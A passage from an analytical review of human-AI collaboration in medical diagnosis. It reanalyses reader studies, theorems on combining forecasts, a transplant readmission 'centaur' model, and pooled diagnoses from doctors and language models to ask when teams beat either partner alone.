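| Knee MRI | simulated | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% | 69% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | simulated | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Bleeding risk, colon videos | simulated | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% | 83% |
| Inflammation, small-bowel capsule videos | simulated | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% | 75% |
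| Ulcerative colitis activity | simulated | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% | 55% |
| Spinal X-rays | real | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% | 88% |
| Colorectal endoscopy | real | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% | 60% |

Every team did better than its clinicians alone, but only the last three also beat the machine. In the other four, clinicians who overrode the machine were wrong more often than right. For the capsule videos, one of these four, the team gave only 21 fewer right answers than the machine out of 4,480 readings.

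Analysing the spinal X-ray study requires the general theorem, because the doctors changed 16 right answers they shared with the machine to wrong ones and fixed only 10 shared wrong ones. The net loss of six was small beside the two corrections, which came to 36 and 33 readings. In the colitis study, departures from a shared judgement helped the team. It gave 70 more right answers than the clinicians alone, and a net 37 of these came from cases in which clinician and machine had agreed. On a yes-or-no question, a clinician who changes a shared wrong answer to the right one must be rejecting advice that agreed with her, perhaps because she looked again. Every participant answered twice, so the counts can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of a second look.

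In all four studies without synergy, the machine was more accurate than the clinicians. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong machine makes people less likely to correct it over time. Their own counts don't support that explanation. In those four studies, clinicians who disagreed with the machine kept their own answer 68–87% of the time, and the machine was right in most of those cases. The figure was 56% for the X-rays and 47% for the colorectal videos, where the teams succeeded.

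Simple arithmetic explains the pattern better. If the machine is more accurate than the clinicians, it is right in most disagreements, so clinicians who override it as often as before will be wrong more often. To beat a strong machine, they have to be more selective about when they override it, and the knee radiologists were hardly selective at all.

The seven studies are a small and uneven sample. In five of them the AI was simulated, so clinicians received advice prepared for the experiment instead of the output of a working diagnostic program. Real programs may fail in ways that a doctor can learn to recognise, such as on blurred images, while invented errors may lack any such sign. That could be why both studies with real AI showed synergy and only one of the five others did, though the clinicians in the two real-AI studies also performed slightly better than the AI to begin with.

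The largest gain, on the X-rays, is based on the least data. Campagner and colleagues describe seven orthopaedic surgeons and 12 images, which would give 84 readings if each surgeon read each image once, but the counts add up to 288. Either way, a nine-point gain on 12 images could be quite different on another 12. All seven comparisons also use the average clinician as the human baseline, so a hospital's best endoscopist might still do better alone than the average team.

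### Why average accuracy cannot settle the matter

A hospital can't predict synergy from just the accuracy of its doctors and the accuracy of an algorithm. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) shows this with a small invented example. Doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5 and are off by 0.75 grades on average, while an algorithm is off by 0.5. Half the patients are of type 1 and half of type 2, and the team's error for each type is a weighted mix of the doctor's error and the algorithm's.

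| Scenario | Doctor's error, type 1 / type 2 | Algorithm's error, type 1 / type 2 | Weight on doctor, type 1 / type 2 | Team's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.65 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.65 | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 1.15 / 0.35 | 0.20 / 0.80 | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.45 |

The doctor's average error is 0.75 and the algorithm's is 0.5 in every scenario, but the team ranges from worse than both to better than both. In scenario 1, the team does worse than both because it relies on the doctor for the patients she judges badly. In scenario 2, it relies on the right partner more often and beats the doctor, but not the algorithm. Scenario 3 uses the same weights as scenario 2, but the partners' strengths differ more, which is enough for the team to beat both.

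The team's gain over the algorithm is the average, across patients, of

weight on the doctor × (algorithm's error − doctor's error)

In scenario 3 this is 0.25 × (0.20 − 1.15) = −0.24 for type 1 and 0.75 × (0.80 − 0.35) = 0.34 for type 2, an average gain of 0.05. Any weight on the doctor produces a loss where she is worse than the machine and a gain where she is better. Synergy requires the weight to shift towards her where she is better, by enough that the gains there exceed the losses elsewhere.

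Donahue and colleagues use the same model to prove that synergy is impossible in two situations. The first is when one partner is at least as good as the other on every type of patient, because the weaker partner then has nothing to correct. The second is when the doctor's weight is the same for every patient. This second result depends on the model's assumption that the team's error on each type of patient lies between its members' errors. Real errors can cancel out. For example, if the true grade is 2, the plain average of a doctor's grade of 3 and an algorithm's grade of 1 is correct.

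In this model, whenever a team achieves synergy, at least one type of patient gains nothing over the doctor alone and may do worse. For every type to do better with the team, the algorithm would have to be better than the doctor on every type, which would make synergy impossible. In scenario 3, the team raises the error for type 2 patients from 0.35 to 0.46. If type 2 patients were, say, older women, a hospital that looked only at the average would miss that the new system had made their care worse.

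### Two honest forecasters

The partners might be able to work out which of them to trust if both were calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the patients given a 70% chance of disease have it, and the same holds for every other probability. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) ask whether any fixed rule for turning the probabilities from a perfectly calibrated doctor and program into a yes or no could be safe. By "safe" they mean only that the rule never does worse than the less accurate partner.

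Only one kind of rule for combining forecasts never does worse than every member of the team. It always follows the same partner, except when the other is completely certain. Averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote (with more than two forecasters) and following whoever is more confident all do worse than every member in some settings.

A hypothetical example shows how a team can beat both of its members. In each of two hospitals, the doctor and the program give every patient either a 90% or a 40% chance of disease.

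| Doctor | Program | Ill at hospital A | Ill at hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90 of 90 | 80 of 90 |
| 90% | 40% | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 40% | 90% | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 40% | 40% | 8 of 10 | 2 of 20 |

The doctor and the program are both calibrated at both hospitals. At hospital A, for example, the doctor gives 100 patients a 90% chance of having the disease, and 90 of them have it. When the two disagree, their estimates average 65%, so a team that averages them would diagnose the disease. Averaging reduces errors at hospital B, where the team makes 12 errors in 130 patients and the doctor or the program alone makes 22. But it increases errors at hospital A, where the team makes 28 in 120 patients and either one alone makes 18.

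The team cannot tell from the two percentages alone which hospital it is in. The doctor's 90% is accurate across all the patients to whom she gives it, but not among those to whom the program gives 40%. The team can learn what a disagreement means only from past records of both forecasts and the outcome.

The exception for certainty fits Meehl's broken leg. If a calibrated partner forecasts 0% or 100%, no other opinion can change that, so following the forecast is always safe. The same isn't true of a 95% forecast. On this basis, Peng and colleagues suggest that one partner make the decisions and the other step in only to stop obvious mistakes. This requires people to feel certain only when they are right, but the radiologists who wrongly held out 238 times may well have felt certain.

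The theorem shows that synergy can't be guaranteed, but it can still occur, as it does with averaging at hospital B. Campagner and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they say it makes synergy "generally impossible" for rules that depend only on the partners' overall accuracy. They also misdescribe the rules, which use each partner's probability for the individual patient as well. But they are right about how a team can avoid the theorem's limit. A clinician can see the patient as well as the two probabilities, so her decision need not follow a fixed rule of this kind.

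Peng and colleagues identify two conditions under which combining forecasts reliably works. The first is that the forecasters' errors are independent. If jurors are each right more often than not and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote is right more often than any single juror. Doctors and programs rarely meet this condition, because a poor scan is hard for both. The second is learning from joint records, which is how a deferral rule can identify the kinds of patient that each partner handles better. For a hospital, this means storing the doctor's first judgement along with the program's advice and the outcome, because records of the final decision alone can't be used to distinguish hospital A from hospital B.

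### What a record of synergy is worth

Some philosophers doubt that synergy should be the goal. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object that synergy shows only that the team scored better than its members, not how they reached a joint answer. It can also be measured only after the fact. A patient who needs a decision today can't check whether the team is right about her, since that would require the answer the team is trying to find, and last year's result may no longer hold after a software update.

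They also point out that synergy is only relative. A careless doctor and a poor program can achieve it by doing slightly better together than either does alone. In the heart-tracing study, a team that was right 71% of the time would have shown synergy, while in the colitis study a team that was right 82% of the time would not have. The usual yes-or-no definition also ignores the size of the gain and the effort behind it, so a team that gains a tenth of a point through an hour of discussion counts the same as one that halves its errors in a minute.

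They fix this by treating synergy as evidence of whether the team's way of working is reliable. They build on computational reliabilism, the view that a person is justified in accepting a computed result if the process behind it usually gives good results for that task, and they extend the process to include the clinician. A patient may then accept the diagnosis of an endoscopist and her tool if that pairing, used in that way, is reliable. A history of synergy counts in the pairing's favour, but so do, for example, tests on new groups of patients, training in how the tool fails, and audits that would catch a decline.

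On this view, synergy is neither necessary nor sufficient. If a program never made a mistake, no team could beat it, yet a doctor who passed on its answers would be perfectly reliable. The view also handles well the objection that synergy is relative, because two poor partners could show synergy but would fail on the other evidence. It is less useful to a patient who needs a decision today. She learns that the process has usually worked, which is about as much as she could learn from any diagnostic test. Ferrario and colleagues also give no fixed weights for the different kinds of evidence, and say that these depend on the setting. Two hospitals could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the same record is good enough.

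Ferrario and colleagues want researchers to aim for "efficient" complementarity, in which the gain justifies the extra time, training and monitoring. This is the easiest of their points to put into practice. The colitis team was right 70 more times in 4,336 readings than the clinicians alone, or about one more correct reading for every 62 videos. Whether that justifies a second look at all 62 depends on how long the second look takes and what happens to the patient whose diagnosis changes.

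## Combining separate judgements by calculation

Clinicians who see a machine's advice often override it in the wrong cases, as the knee radiologists did. One way to avoid this is to have the clinician and the machine judge the patient separately and combine their judgements with a formula, so that the clinician no longer chooses when to override the machine.

Researchers can test combined judgements using stored answers, which costs little and lets them try thousands of combinations. If the combined answers are more accurate than the machine's alone, the clinicians' judgements contain usable information that the machine's output lacks. But a clinician at work might not contribute that information, because she might see the machine's answer first and abandon a correct judgement of her own, or be too rushed to form one.

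### The transplant study at the Mayo Clinic

In *Algorithm, Human, or the Centaur*, Dean, Orfanoudaki and colleagues, including Saghafian, tried to predict which transplant patients would be readmitted within 30 days of discharge. Their centaur is a single model, as Saghafian and Idan define the term. The records cover 1,537 patients who received a kidney (67.5%), a liver (23.7%) or a heart (8.8%) at Mayo Clinic Arizona between 2015 and 2018, 23% of whom were readmitted within 30 days.

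The researchers built the centaur as follows:

1. They trained a model, f, to predict readmission from a patient's record, x, which includes age, details of the donor and organ, and blood glucose readings. The best of the six methods they tried was XGBoost, which adds up the results of many small decision trees.
2. They asked 38 clinicians to estimate the risk for up to five patients each, using the same information that f had. This produced 125 assessments of 83 patients. They then fitted a second model, l, to imitate these estimates for every patient in the records.
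3. They added l(x) to each record as an extra item and trained XGBoost again on x and l(x) together. The result, q(x, l(x)), is the centaur.

The expert model is a simple sum:

l(x) = −0.5012 + 0.0023 × age + 0.0081 × body mass index + 0.0033 × creatinine + 0.0015 × average blood glucose in the last 24 hours + 0.0161 if the patient has a history of diabetes + 0.0246 × HbA1c

Creatinine reflects how well the kidneys work, and HbA1c reflects blood sugar over the past few months. For a 60-year-old with diabetes, a body mass index of 30, creatinine of 2, average glucose of 160 and HbA1c of 7, the sum is 0.31, so the model predicts that an expert would put this patient's risk at 31%.

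| | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expert model, l | 57.1% | 75.6% |
| Machine, f | 84.0% | 86.8% |
| Centaur, q | 86.4% | 88.1% |

The centaur outperformed both the machine and the expert model, though it made only one more correct prediction than the machine for about every 77 patients. The expert model was barely better than guessing. Predicting that no patient would return would have been correct 77% of the time.

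### Did the clinicians add anything?

Because l(x) is an imitation calculated from the record, it adds no new facts about a patient. The clinicians in the survey also saw only the record, so their own estimates included no bedside observations. Dean and colleagues list this missing "tacit knowledge" among the study's limitations.

Their own mathematics points the same way. They prove that the centaur's improvement in squared error over f depends on the average, across patients, of

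(y − f(x)) × (l(x) − l̂(x))

where y is the outcome and l̂(x) is the closest imitation of l that a model of f's type can build from x. The first bracket is what f fails to predict, and the second is the part of the expert's estimate that f's own inputs can't reproduce. If f's type of model can reproduce l exactly, the second bracket is zero for every patient and the centaur gains nothing. An ordinary linear model can reproduce this l exactly, because l is itself linear.

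The gain probably arises because XGBoost is not a linear model. Its trees split patients on one item at a time, for example by whether average glucose is above 160. Approximating a weighted sum of six items takes many such splits, and each further split is fitted to fewer patients. The training set had only about 1,150 patients, of whom about 265 returned. With l(x) in the record, a single split can separate patients with a high sum from those with a low one.

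If so, the clinicians supplied a useful shortcut for a program with limited data. Suggesting which items to add up and with what weights is a real contribution, but it should shrink as the hospital collects more records. The same improvement may not even require clinicians. Replacing l with a sum whose weights are random or come from the readmission data would test this. If either sum improved XGBoost as much, the experts' opinions would have been irrelevant.

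Dean and colleagues read the result more favourably. They conclude that l contributed "unique and complementary information" because it was almost unrelated to f (a correlation of 0.015). But l was almost unrelated to the outcome as well (0.08), so its low correlation with f could also mean that it contains very little information.

They also note that the clinicians sometimes gave a higher risk than the machine to patients who did return. Their percentages work out to 7 of 24 assessments of these patients. But the clinicians also gave a higher risk than the machine in 63 of 101 assessments of patients who did not return. Weak forecasters who tend to overestimate risk would produce this pattern without any insight. When two clinicians reviewed the same patient, their agreement was only slightly better than chance.

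### From the centaur's forecast to a doctor's

A hospital would presumably show the centaur's forecast to a clinician, so Dean and colleagues also estimated the effect of doing so. In the survey, clinicians had given a second estimate after seeing f's prediction. The researchers fitted a model to these second estimates, in which a prediction 10 points higher raised the clinician's estimate by 2.5 points. They then simulated showing the centaur's forecasts to clinicians with similar backgrounds.

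With the centaur's advice, the simulated doctors reached an AUC of 73.5%, up from 55.4% without advice. On the same patients, the centaur alone reached 83.6% and the ordinary machine 81.6%. This is augmentation without synergy, because the advice helped the doctors but they still did worse than the centaur alone. Their AUC was 10.1 points below the centaur's, five times the 2 points that the expert model had added. Dean and colleagues hope that clinicians will trust a centaur more because its reasoning is closer to theirs. The simulation can't test that, because it assumes that clinicians give the centaur's advice the same weight as they gave the machine's.

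The real clinicians improved much less than the simulated ones, from 55.0% to 61.2%. The simulation may be too optimistic because a fitted model, unlike a real person, responds the same way every time. The improvement also differed greatly between specialties, with endocrinologists going from 50.9% to 52.2% and transplant specialists from 64.8% to 87.7%. That 87.7% is higher than the machine's overall 84.0%, but it comes from 12 people who assessed at most five patients each, and the machine may also have done better than usual on those patients.

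Dean and colleagues also modelled the savings they report. They assume that a readmission costs $27,000, that extra care to prevent one costs $2,000–4,000 per patient, and that this care works 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. On these assumptions, the hospital saves money when the centaur advises its clinicians, even if the care works only half the time. If the care works half the time and costs $3,000 per patient, the hospital breaks even when 22% of the patients who get it would otherwise have returned. Since 23% of all patients returned, the hospital could break even by giving the extra care to everybody.

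The figures compare the centaur with unaided clinicians, so they don't show what it would save beyond the machine's ordinary advice. In 40% of cases, the clinicians also said they would not change a patient's care even if they knew the risk was high.

### Pooling diagnoses from doctors and language models

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, merged doctors' actual answers rather than an imitation of them. They came from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise on short written cases. One case describes a 40-year-old woman with two weeks of worsening chest pain, a cough and a fever, a normal X-ray, and "recent construction in Ohio". The study used 2,133 cases and 40,762 lists of diagnoses from 3,669 doctors, more than half of them still in training. Five language models (Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4,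 Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B) each gave up to five diagnoses for every case, most likely first.

The answers were free text, so the researchers first had to identify which ones meant the same thing. They used SNOMED CT, a medical dictionary that gives each concept a number and lists its synonyms. After tidying spelling, plurals and acronyms, they found an exact match for 84% of the doctors' diagnoses and 78% of the models'. For the rest, they used a language program to find the concept closest in meaning, so that "Chlamydia infection" became "Chlamydial infection (disorder)". When they tested this method on answers that already had an exact match, it gave the same concept 99.4% of the time.

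Each diagnosis then earned points according to its place on a list: 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Suppose that a doctor and two models consider the woman with chest pain and have equal weight. (These answers are invented.)

| | First (1 point) | Second (1/2 point) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | asthma | histoplasmosis |
| Model A | pulmonary embolism | histoplasmosis |
| Model B | pneumonia | histoplasmosis |

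Histoplasmosis, a fungal infection that people can catch from disturbed soil, gets 1.5 points and the other diagnoses get 1 each. It comes first on the merged list, although nobody ranked it first.

In the study, the points also depended on a weight for each member, which the researchers learned from a fifth of the cases and tested on the rest. A correct answer raised a member's weight more when more of the others were wrong. In a group of three, a member gained 2/3 for being the only one to get a case right and nothing for a case that everyone got right. All doctors shared one weight, because many had answered only a few cases. Groups with equal weights also generally beat their individual members, so the result doesn't depend on the weighting.

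### What each extra member adds

A single doctor listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of cases, and five doctors together did so in 78%. The first few doctors added the most. The 2024 preprint *Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses* reports 65.0% for the best model, Claude 3 Opus, and 71.8% for all five models together. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because doctors could choose to name only one diagnosis.

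Groups that mixed doctors and models did best, and even one doctor paired with one model could outperform either alone. Adding one doctor improved the results of all five models, even though four of them were better than the average doctor, and adding more doctors helped further. Adding a model to a group of doctors also helped, and adding one of the two best models helped more than adding another doctor. Even Llama 2, which was worse than the average doctor, usually improved a group slightly.

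Adding doctors' judgements to the models' made the first-ranked diagnosis more accurate, but adding the other four models to Claude did not. All five models together ranked the correct diagnosis first in 48.2% of cases, compared with 48.7% for Claude alone.

This is much better evidence than the transplant study that human judgement contains something a machine can use. It is less clear how much of the gain would carry over to a clinic. The platform's editors may have left out both very rare and very ordinary cases, and Zöller and colleagues describe the gains as likely an upper bound. However, the doctors worked from text somebody else had written and couldn't use what they would notice in person, so the study could underestimate them. All five models are also now several generations old.

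Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Digital Health*, used language models to merge the judgements. According to HealthManagement.org's *human ai collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions*, they tested five models, including GPT-4o and o1, on 35 consecutive case records from Massachusetts General Hospital. Resident doctors first listed their diagnoses without help, and the researchers then gave these lists to the models. One doctor's list sometimes improved a model's answer and sometimes made it worse, but lists pooled from several doctors consistently improved both the model's top diagnosis and its full list.

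This is probably because a model can anchor on one doctor's wrong idea, whereas when several doctors contribute, their wrong ideas differ and the right one recurs. With only 35 cases, however, a single case changes accuracy by almost three percentage points. Doctors' pooled lists are also accurate without a model, as the 78% above shows, so a model that has read them needs to be more accurate than both the pooled list and its own unaided answer.

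### How much the errors overlap

Merging helps only to the extent that the members make different errors. If three people are each right 67.8% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.678³ + 3 × 0.678² × 0.322 = 75.6%

In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), novices who diagnosed lung cancer without AI had this individual accuracy, but their majority vote was only 70.5% accurate. Because they tended to be wrong about the same patients, the vote missed about two thirds of the possible gain.

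Cases that are hard for a model tend to be hard for doctors too, so their errors cancel only partly. In Zöller's study, when a model missed the correct diagnosis, a doctor listed it 30–38% of the time, depending on the model. If the errors had been independent, this would have been 51%, the doctors' overall rate. The Max Planck Society's summary of the study, *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, therefore goes too far when it attributes the success of mixed groups to errors that "cancel each other out".

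When a doctor and a model were both wrong, however, they seldom chose the same wrong diagnosis, whereas two models that were both wrong did so far more often. This difference matters more when there are thousands of possible answers, because a mixed group's wrong answers are spread over many diagnoses while its correct answers all agree, as with the woman's histoplasmosis. It doesn't help with a yes-or-no question, where everyone who is wrong gives the same answer.

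Models also tend to get the same items right and wrong outside medicine. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested whether people and four models could spot synthetic legal evidence in a set of 999 images. Correctness correlated at 0.66–0.84 between pairs of models, but at only 0.26–0.34 between people and a model.

There is reason to expect doctors and models to fail differently. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites evidence that doctors who are tired or burnt out report more major errors, and that a model's accuracy can change when the same clinical facts are presented in a different order. But language models learn largely from human writing, including medical text that reflects doctors' habits of thought, so they may pick up the habits that mislead doctors. For example, both can fix on a first impression, though not necessarily with the same patients. The paper rightly concludes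 that a hospital has to measure how much their errors overlap on its own cases.

Better models may also leave doctors with less to correct. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared doctors with a clinical program called Doctorina and four general language models on 150 primary care cases. Doctorina's first diagnosis was right in 82% of cases, compared with about 57% for the doctors. In 19 of the 27 cases it missed, at least one of the other models was right. In seven of the remaining eight, every doctor who answered was also wrong, so at most one case was solved by a doctor and by none of the machines. Eight cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but this looks more like late centaur chess than like Zöller's results with the models of 2024.

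### A vote with a human tie-breaker

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler formula based on voting. A person and a machine judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this with stored judgements from ten datasets, four of them medical, and compared it with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the machine's advice and then decides. The medical data included the colonoscopy videos from Reverberi and colleagues.

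The vote was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. Most of the difference comes from how each arrangement handles disagreement:

| When person and machine disagree | Share of all cases | Advised person ends up right | Tie-breaker is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine is right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| Machine is wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who saw correct advice that contradicted them usually kept their own wrong answer. Tie-breakers, who had no earlier answer to defend, sided with the machine twice as often. They also made more mistakes when the machine was wrong, but those cases were less common.

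This shows that the vote is better than advice, but not that it is better than the machine. In 100 cases, the tie-breakers would correctly settle about 15 disagreements in the first row and 6 in the second, for a total of 21. Accepting the machine's answer every time would also get 21 right. On average, the vote roughly matched the machine alone, though Berger and colleagues found that it did better in datasets where advised people already beat the machine. The vote also needed a second person in 22–49% of cases.

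The arithmetic of the vote explains why it struggles against a strong machine. The vote overrules the machine only when both people disagree with it. If each person is right with probability h and the machine with probability m, and their errors are independent, then on a yes-or-no question

vote − machine = h² × (1 − m) − (1 − h)² × m

A majority vote of two doctors and a machine is more accurate than the machine alone when the doctors are more likely to both be right while the machine is wrong than to both be wrong while the machine is right. If each doctor is right 70% of the time, the machine is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the vote is right 82.6% of the time. If the machine improves to 90%, the vote reaches only 86.8%, so including the doctors makes the result worse. The break-even point is a machine accuracy of 84.5%, and shared errors would usually lower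 it.

Other merging methods can also fail. In a 2026 study of venture forecasting, combining human and machine judgements did not help. A formula that learns its weights from past cases is partly protected against this, because it can give a strong machine more weight than the doctors. If the doctors' answers add no information to the machine's, the best weight for them is zero.

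## Experiments with clinicians reading images and planning treatment

A clinician who uses decision support usually sees the machine's advice and then decides, although a formula can instead combine their separate judgements. Researchers test the usual arrangement with reader studies, in which clinicians judge stored cases with and without advice. If the researchers also record the machine's own answers, they can compare the advised clinicians with both the clinicians alone and the machine alone. Most machines in these studies are predictive models trained for one narrow task, such as telling melanomas from harmless moles.

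### Six comparisons from two experiments

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, reanalysed two of these studies, one of chest X-rays and one of suspected melanomas. They divided the 8,723 reads (each one clinician's judgement of one case) into six settings. In every setting, clinicians with the machine's advice scored better than clinicians alone but worse than the machine alone.

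The scores are Brier rewards. A forecaster who gives probability p scores 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. A clinician who says 70% scores 0.91 if the patient has the disease and 0.51 if not. The table gives the differences in average reward, with standard errors in brackets. The last column, calculated from the two before it, is the clinician's gain from the advice as a share of the machine's lead over the unaided clinician.

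| Setting | Reads | Team minus machine | Team minus clinician | Share of lead recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays without history (design 2) | 1,980 | −0.0175 (0.0055) | +0.0056 (0.0026) | 24% |
| X-rays plus history (design 2) | 1,977 | −0.0143 (0.0063) | +0.0024 (0.0031) | 14% |
| X-rays without history (design 3) | 875 | −0.0246 (0.0091) | +0.0185 (0.0073) | 43% |
| X-rays plus history (design 3) | 875 | −0.0157 (0.0073) | +0.0106 (0.0076) | 40% |
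| Melanoma, plain advice | 1,508 | −0.0206 (0.0108) | +0.0836 (0.0107) | 80% |
| Melanoma, advice with explanations | 1,508 | −0.0328 (0.0108) | +0.0713 (0.0107) | 68% |

The result is less uniform than "six out of six" suggests. In the two X-ray settings where radiologists also saw the patient's history, the gain over the unaided radiologist could easily be due to chance. The team's losses to the machine are mostly two to three times their standard errors. This is fairly good evidence, but not the "far larger" margin that Khosravi and Huo describe. The six settings are also not independent, since the two melanoma rows come from the same clinicians looking at the same lesions.

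In all six of Khosravi and Huo's settings, the machine started out better than the average clinician. In Campagner and colleagues' seven studies, only teams whose clinicians started out better than the machine went on to beat it. Khosravi and Huo's settings therefore cover only the harder case, in which the clinician has to improve on a machine that already performs better.

### Dermatologists and melanoma

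The melanoma data come from *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024). The 116 participants, nearly all dermatologists, each classified 14 lesions, plus one repeat, as melanomas or moles from magnified photographs. All but seven, who joined later, first did this without AI help. At least two weeks later, the whole group judged the lesions with an AI program's diagnosis in view. After at least two more weeks, they judged them again with the diagnosis and an explanation, which named the suspicious features and outlined them on the image.

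In the study by Chanda and colleagues, clinicians' balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 66.2% alone, 72.3% with plain advice and 73.2% with explanations, while the program's was 81%. Of the 109 clinicians who could be compared, 77 did better with plain advice than alone and 31 did worse.

The clinicians agreed with the program 77% of the time overall and 63% of the time when it was wrong. These figures imply that they agreed with about 80% of its correct diagnoses, so they were only a little more likely to accept good advice than bad. In 100 lesions, they would have overridden the program about 23 times and been right about 7 of those times. Overrides improve on the program's accuracy only if more than half of them are right.

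Advice without explanations closed about 41% of the gap between the clinicians and the program when measured by balanced accuracy, and 80% when measured by Brier reward. The clinicians gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating from 1 to 10 instead of a probability, so the Brier figures depend on how those answers are converted. Whether explanations helped also depends on the measure. Chanda and colleagues found that adding explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, though it raised the clinicians' trust in the program and their confidence in themselves. A follow-up with 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), found that explanations raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, which would still leave most of the gap in the earlier study.

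All 109 clinicians who judged the lesions both alone and with advice judged them alone first, so some of their improvement may come from seeing the lesions a second time.

### Why radiologists with good advice did not improve

The chest X-ray data come from a much larger experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read 324 past cases from Stanford's hospitals. The machine was CheXpert, a 2019 program trained on 224,316 chest X-rays that gives a probability for each of several abnormalities. Its only input is the image. Radiologists normally also see the clinical history, which here meant the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

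Agarwal and colleagues tested four conditions: the X-ray alone, with history, with the machine's probabilities, or with both. They used three designs because each has a different weakness.

| Design | Radiologists | Patients per radiologist | Order of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 | Each patient once, with 15 patients in each condition |
| 2 | 33 | 60 | Each patient four times, once in each condition, at least two weeks apart |
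| 3 | 35 | 50 | Each patient twice, first without advice and then with it |

Design 1 prevents memory of a case from affecting the results, but unlike designs 2 and 3, it can't show how one radiologist's opinion of one patient changes. For each patient, the radiologists used a slider to give the probability of each abnormality and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

No definitive test exists for most of these abnormalities, so the researchers treated the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital as the right answer. An individual reader could occasionally be right when the panel was wrong. But the main results held up when the researchers defined the right answer in other ways, including using only cases on which the panel was clear.

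CheXpert's AUC was 85%, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined the radiologists' unaided estimates with the machine's reached 88%, so the radiologists' estimates contained useful information that the machine's lacked. With the machine's advice, the radiologists moved their estimates 18% closer to the machine's, but on average they got no closer to the panel's answer. They also took about 4% longer. Having the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

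The average hides gains and losses that cancel out. Advice helped when the machine was confident that an abnormality was absent, and it made radiologists worse when the machine was unsure. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists combined the two sources:

log(odds with advice) = b × log(machine's evidence) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

Odds are the chance of disease divided by the chance of no disease. The machine's evidence is how many times more likely its output is for a patient with the abnormality than for one without it. An ideal reader would give a weight of 1 to both the machine's evidence (b) and her own assessment (d), and would count only the evidence that the machine adds to what she already knows. The radiologists' estimated weights were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88.

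Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the machine provides new evidence that should multiply the odds by 6. Her estimate should rise to 60%, but with the estimated weights it rises only to 32%. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect. It wastes good advice, but they show that it can't do harm by itself, because her estimate still moves in the right direction, though not far enough.

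The harm comes from a second error, treating the machine's estimate as independent of one's own. Suppose 20% of patients have the abnormality. The radiologist notices a faint shadow and estimates 40%, and the machine also gives 40% because of the same shadow. She has learned nothing new, so she should stay at 40%. But the machine's figure is twice the usual rate, so if she takes it as separate evidence, it seems to confirm her suspicion. With the estimated weights, she goes up to 47%. (The figures in both examples are invented.) The radiologists did something very similar. When the machine gave a probability between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised their estimates on average, although it should have lowered them according to the model of an ideal reader.

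The researchers checked this explanation by sorting the radiologists' assessments by whether the theory predicted that advice would help or hurt. Error, the distance between the radiologist's probability and the panel's yes (1) or no (0), averaged 0.22 overall. In the 25% of assessments where advice should have helped, it reduced the error by 0.095. In the 23% where it should have hurt, it increased the error by 0.042. In the remaining 52%, where the theory allowed either outcome, the error rose by 0.032. Weighted by frequency, these changes nearly cancel out.

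Simple distrust doesn't explain the result well. The radiologists had seen the program's output on 50 example cases, and only 16% thought it inaccurate. The model describes only what they did with the advice, and Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether they reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of how the program works. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found automation neglect in a separate experiment.

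About 48% of the radiologists improved with advice. Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 of them and found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed all 227 and found that, among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence more closely matched their accuracy gained more. This fits Campagner and colleagues' view that a person needs to know when she is likely to be wrong to work well with a machine.

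Khosravi and Huo found small gains in the same data, but they left out design 1, which has most of the radiologists, because it has no paired readings. They also used squared errors, while Agarwal and colleagues used plain distances. If advice raises a radiologist's estimate from 5% to 15% for both a healthy patient and an ill one, her average distance from the truth stays the same, but her average Brier reward rises from 0.55 to 0.63, because squaring penalises a confident miss heavily. Overall, the advice seems to have had little effect on average accuracy and may have made some bad misses less extreme.

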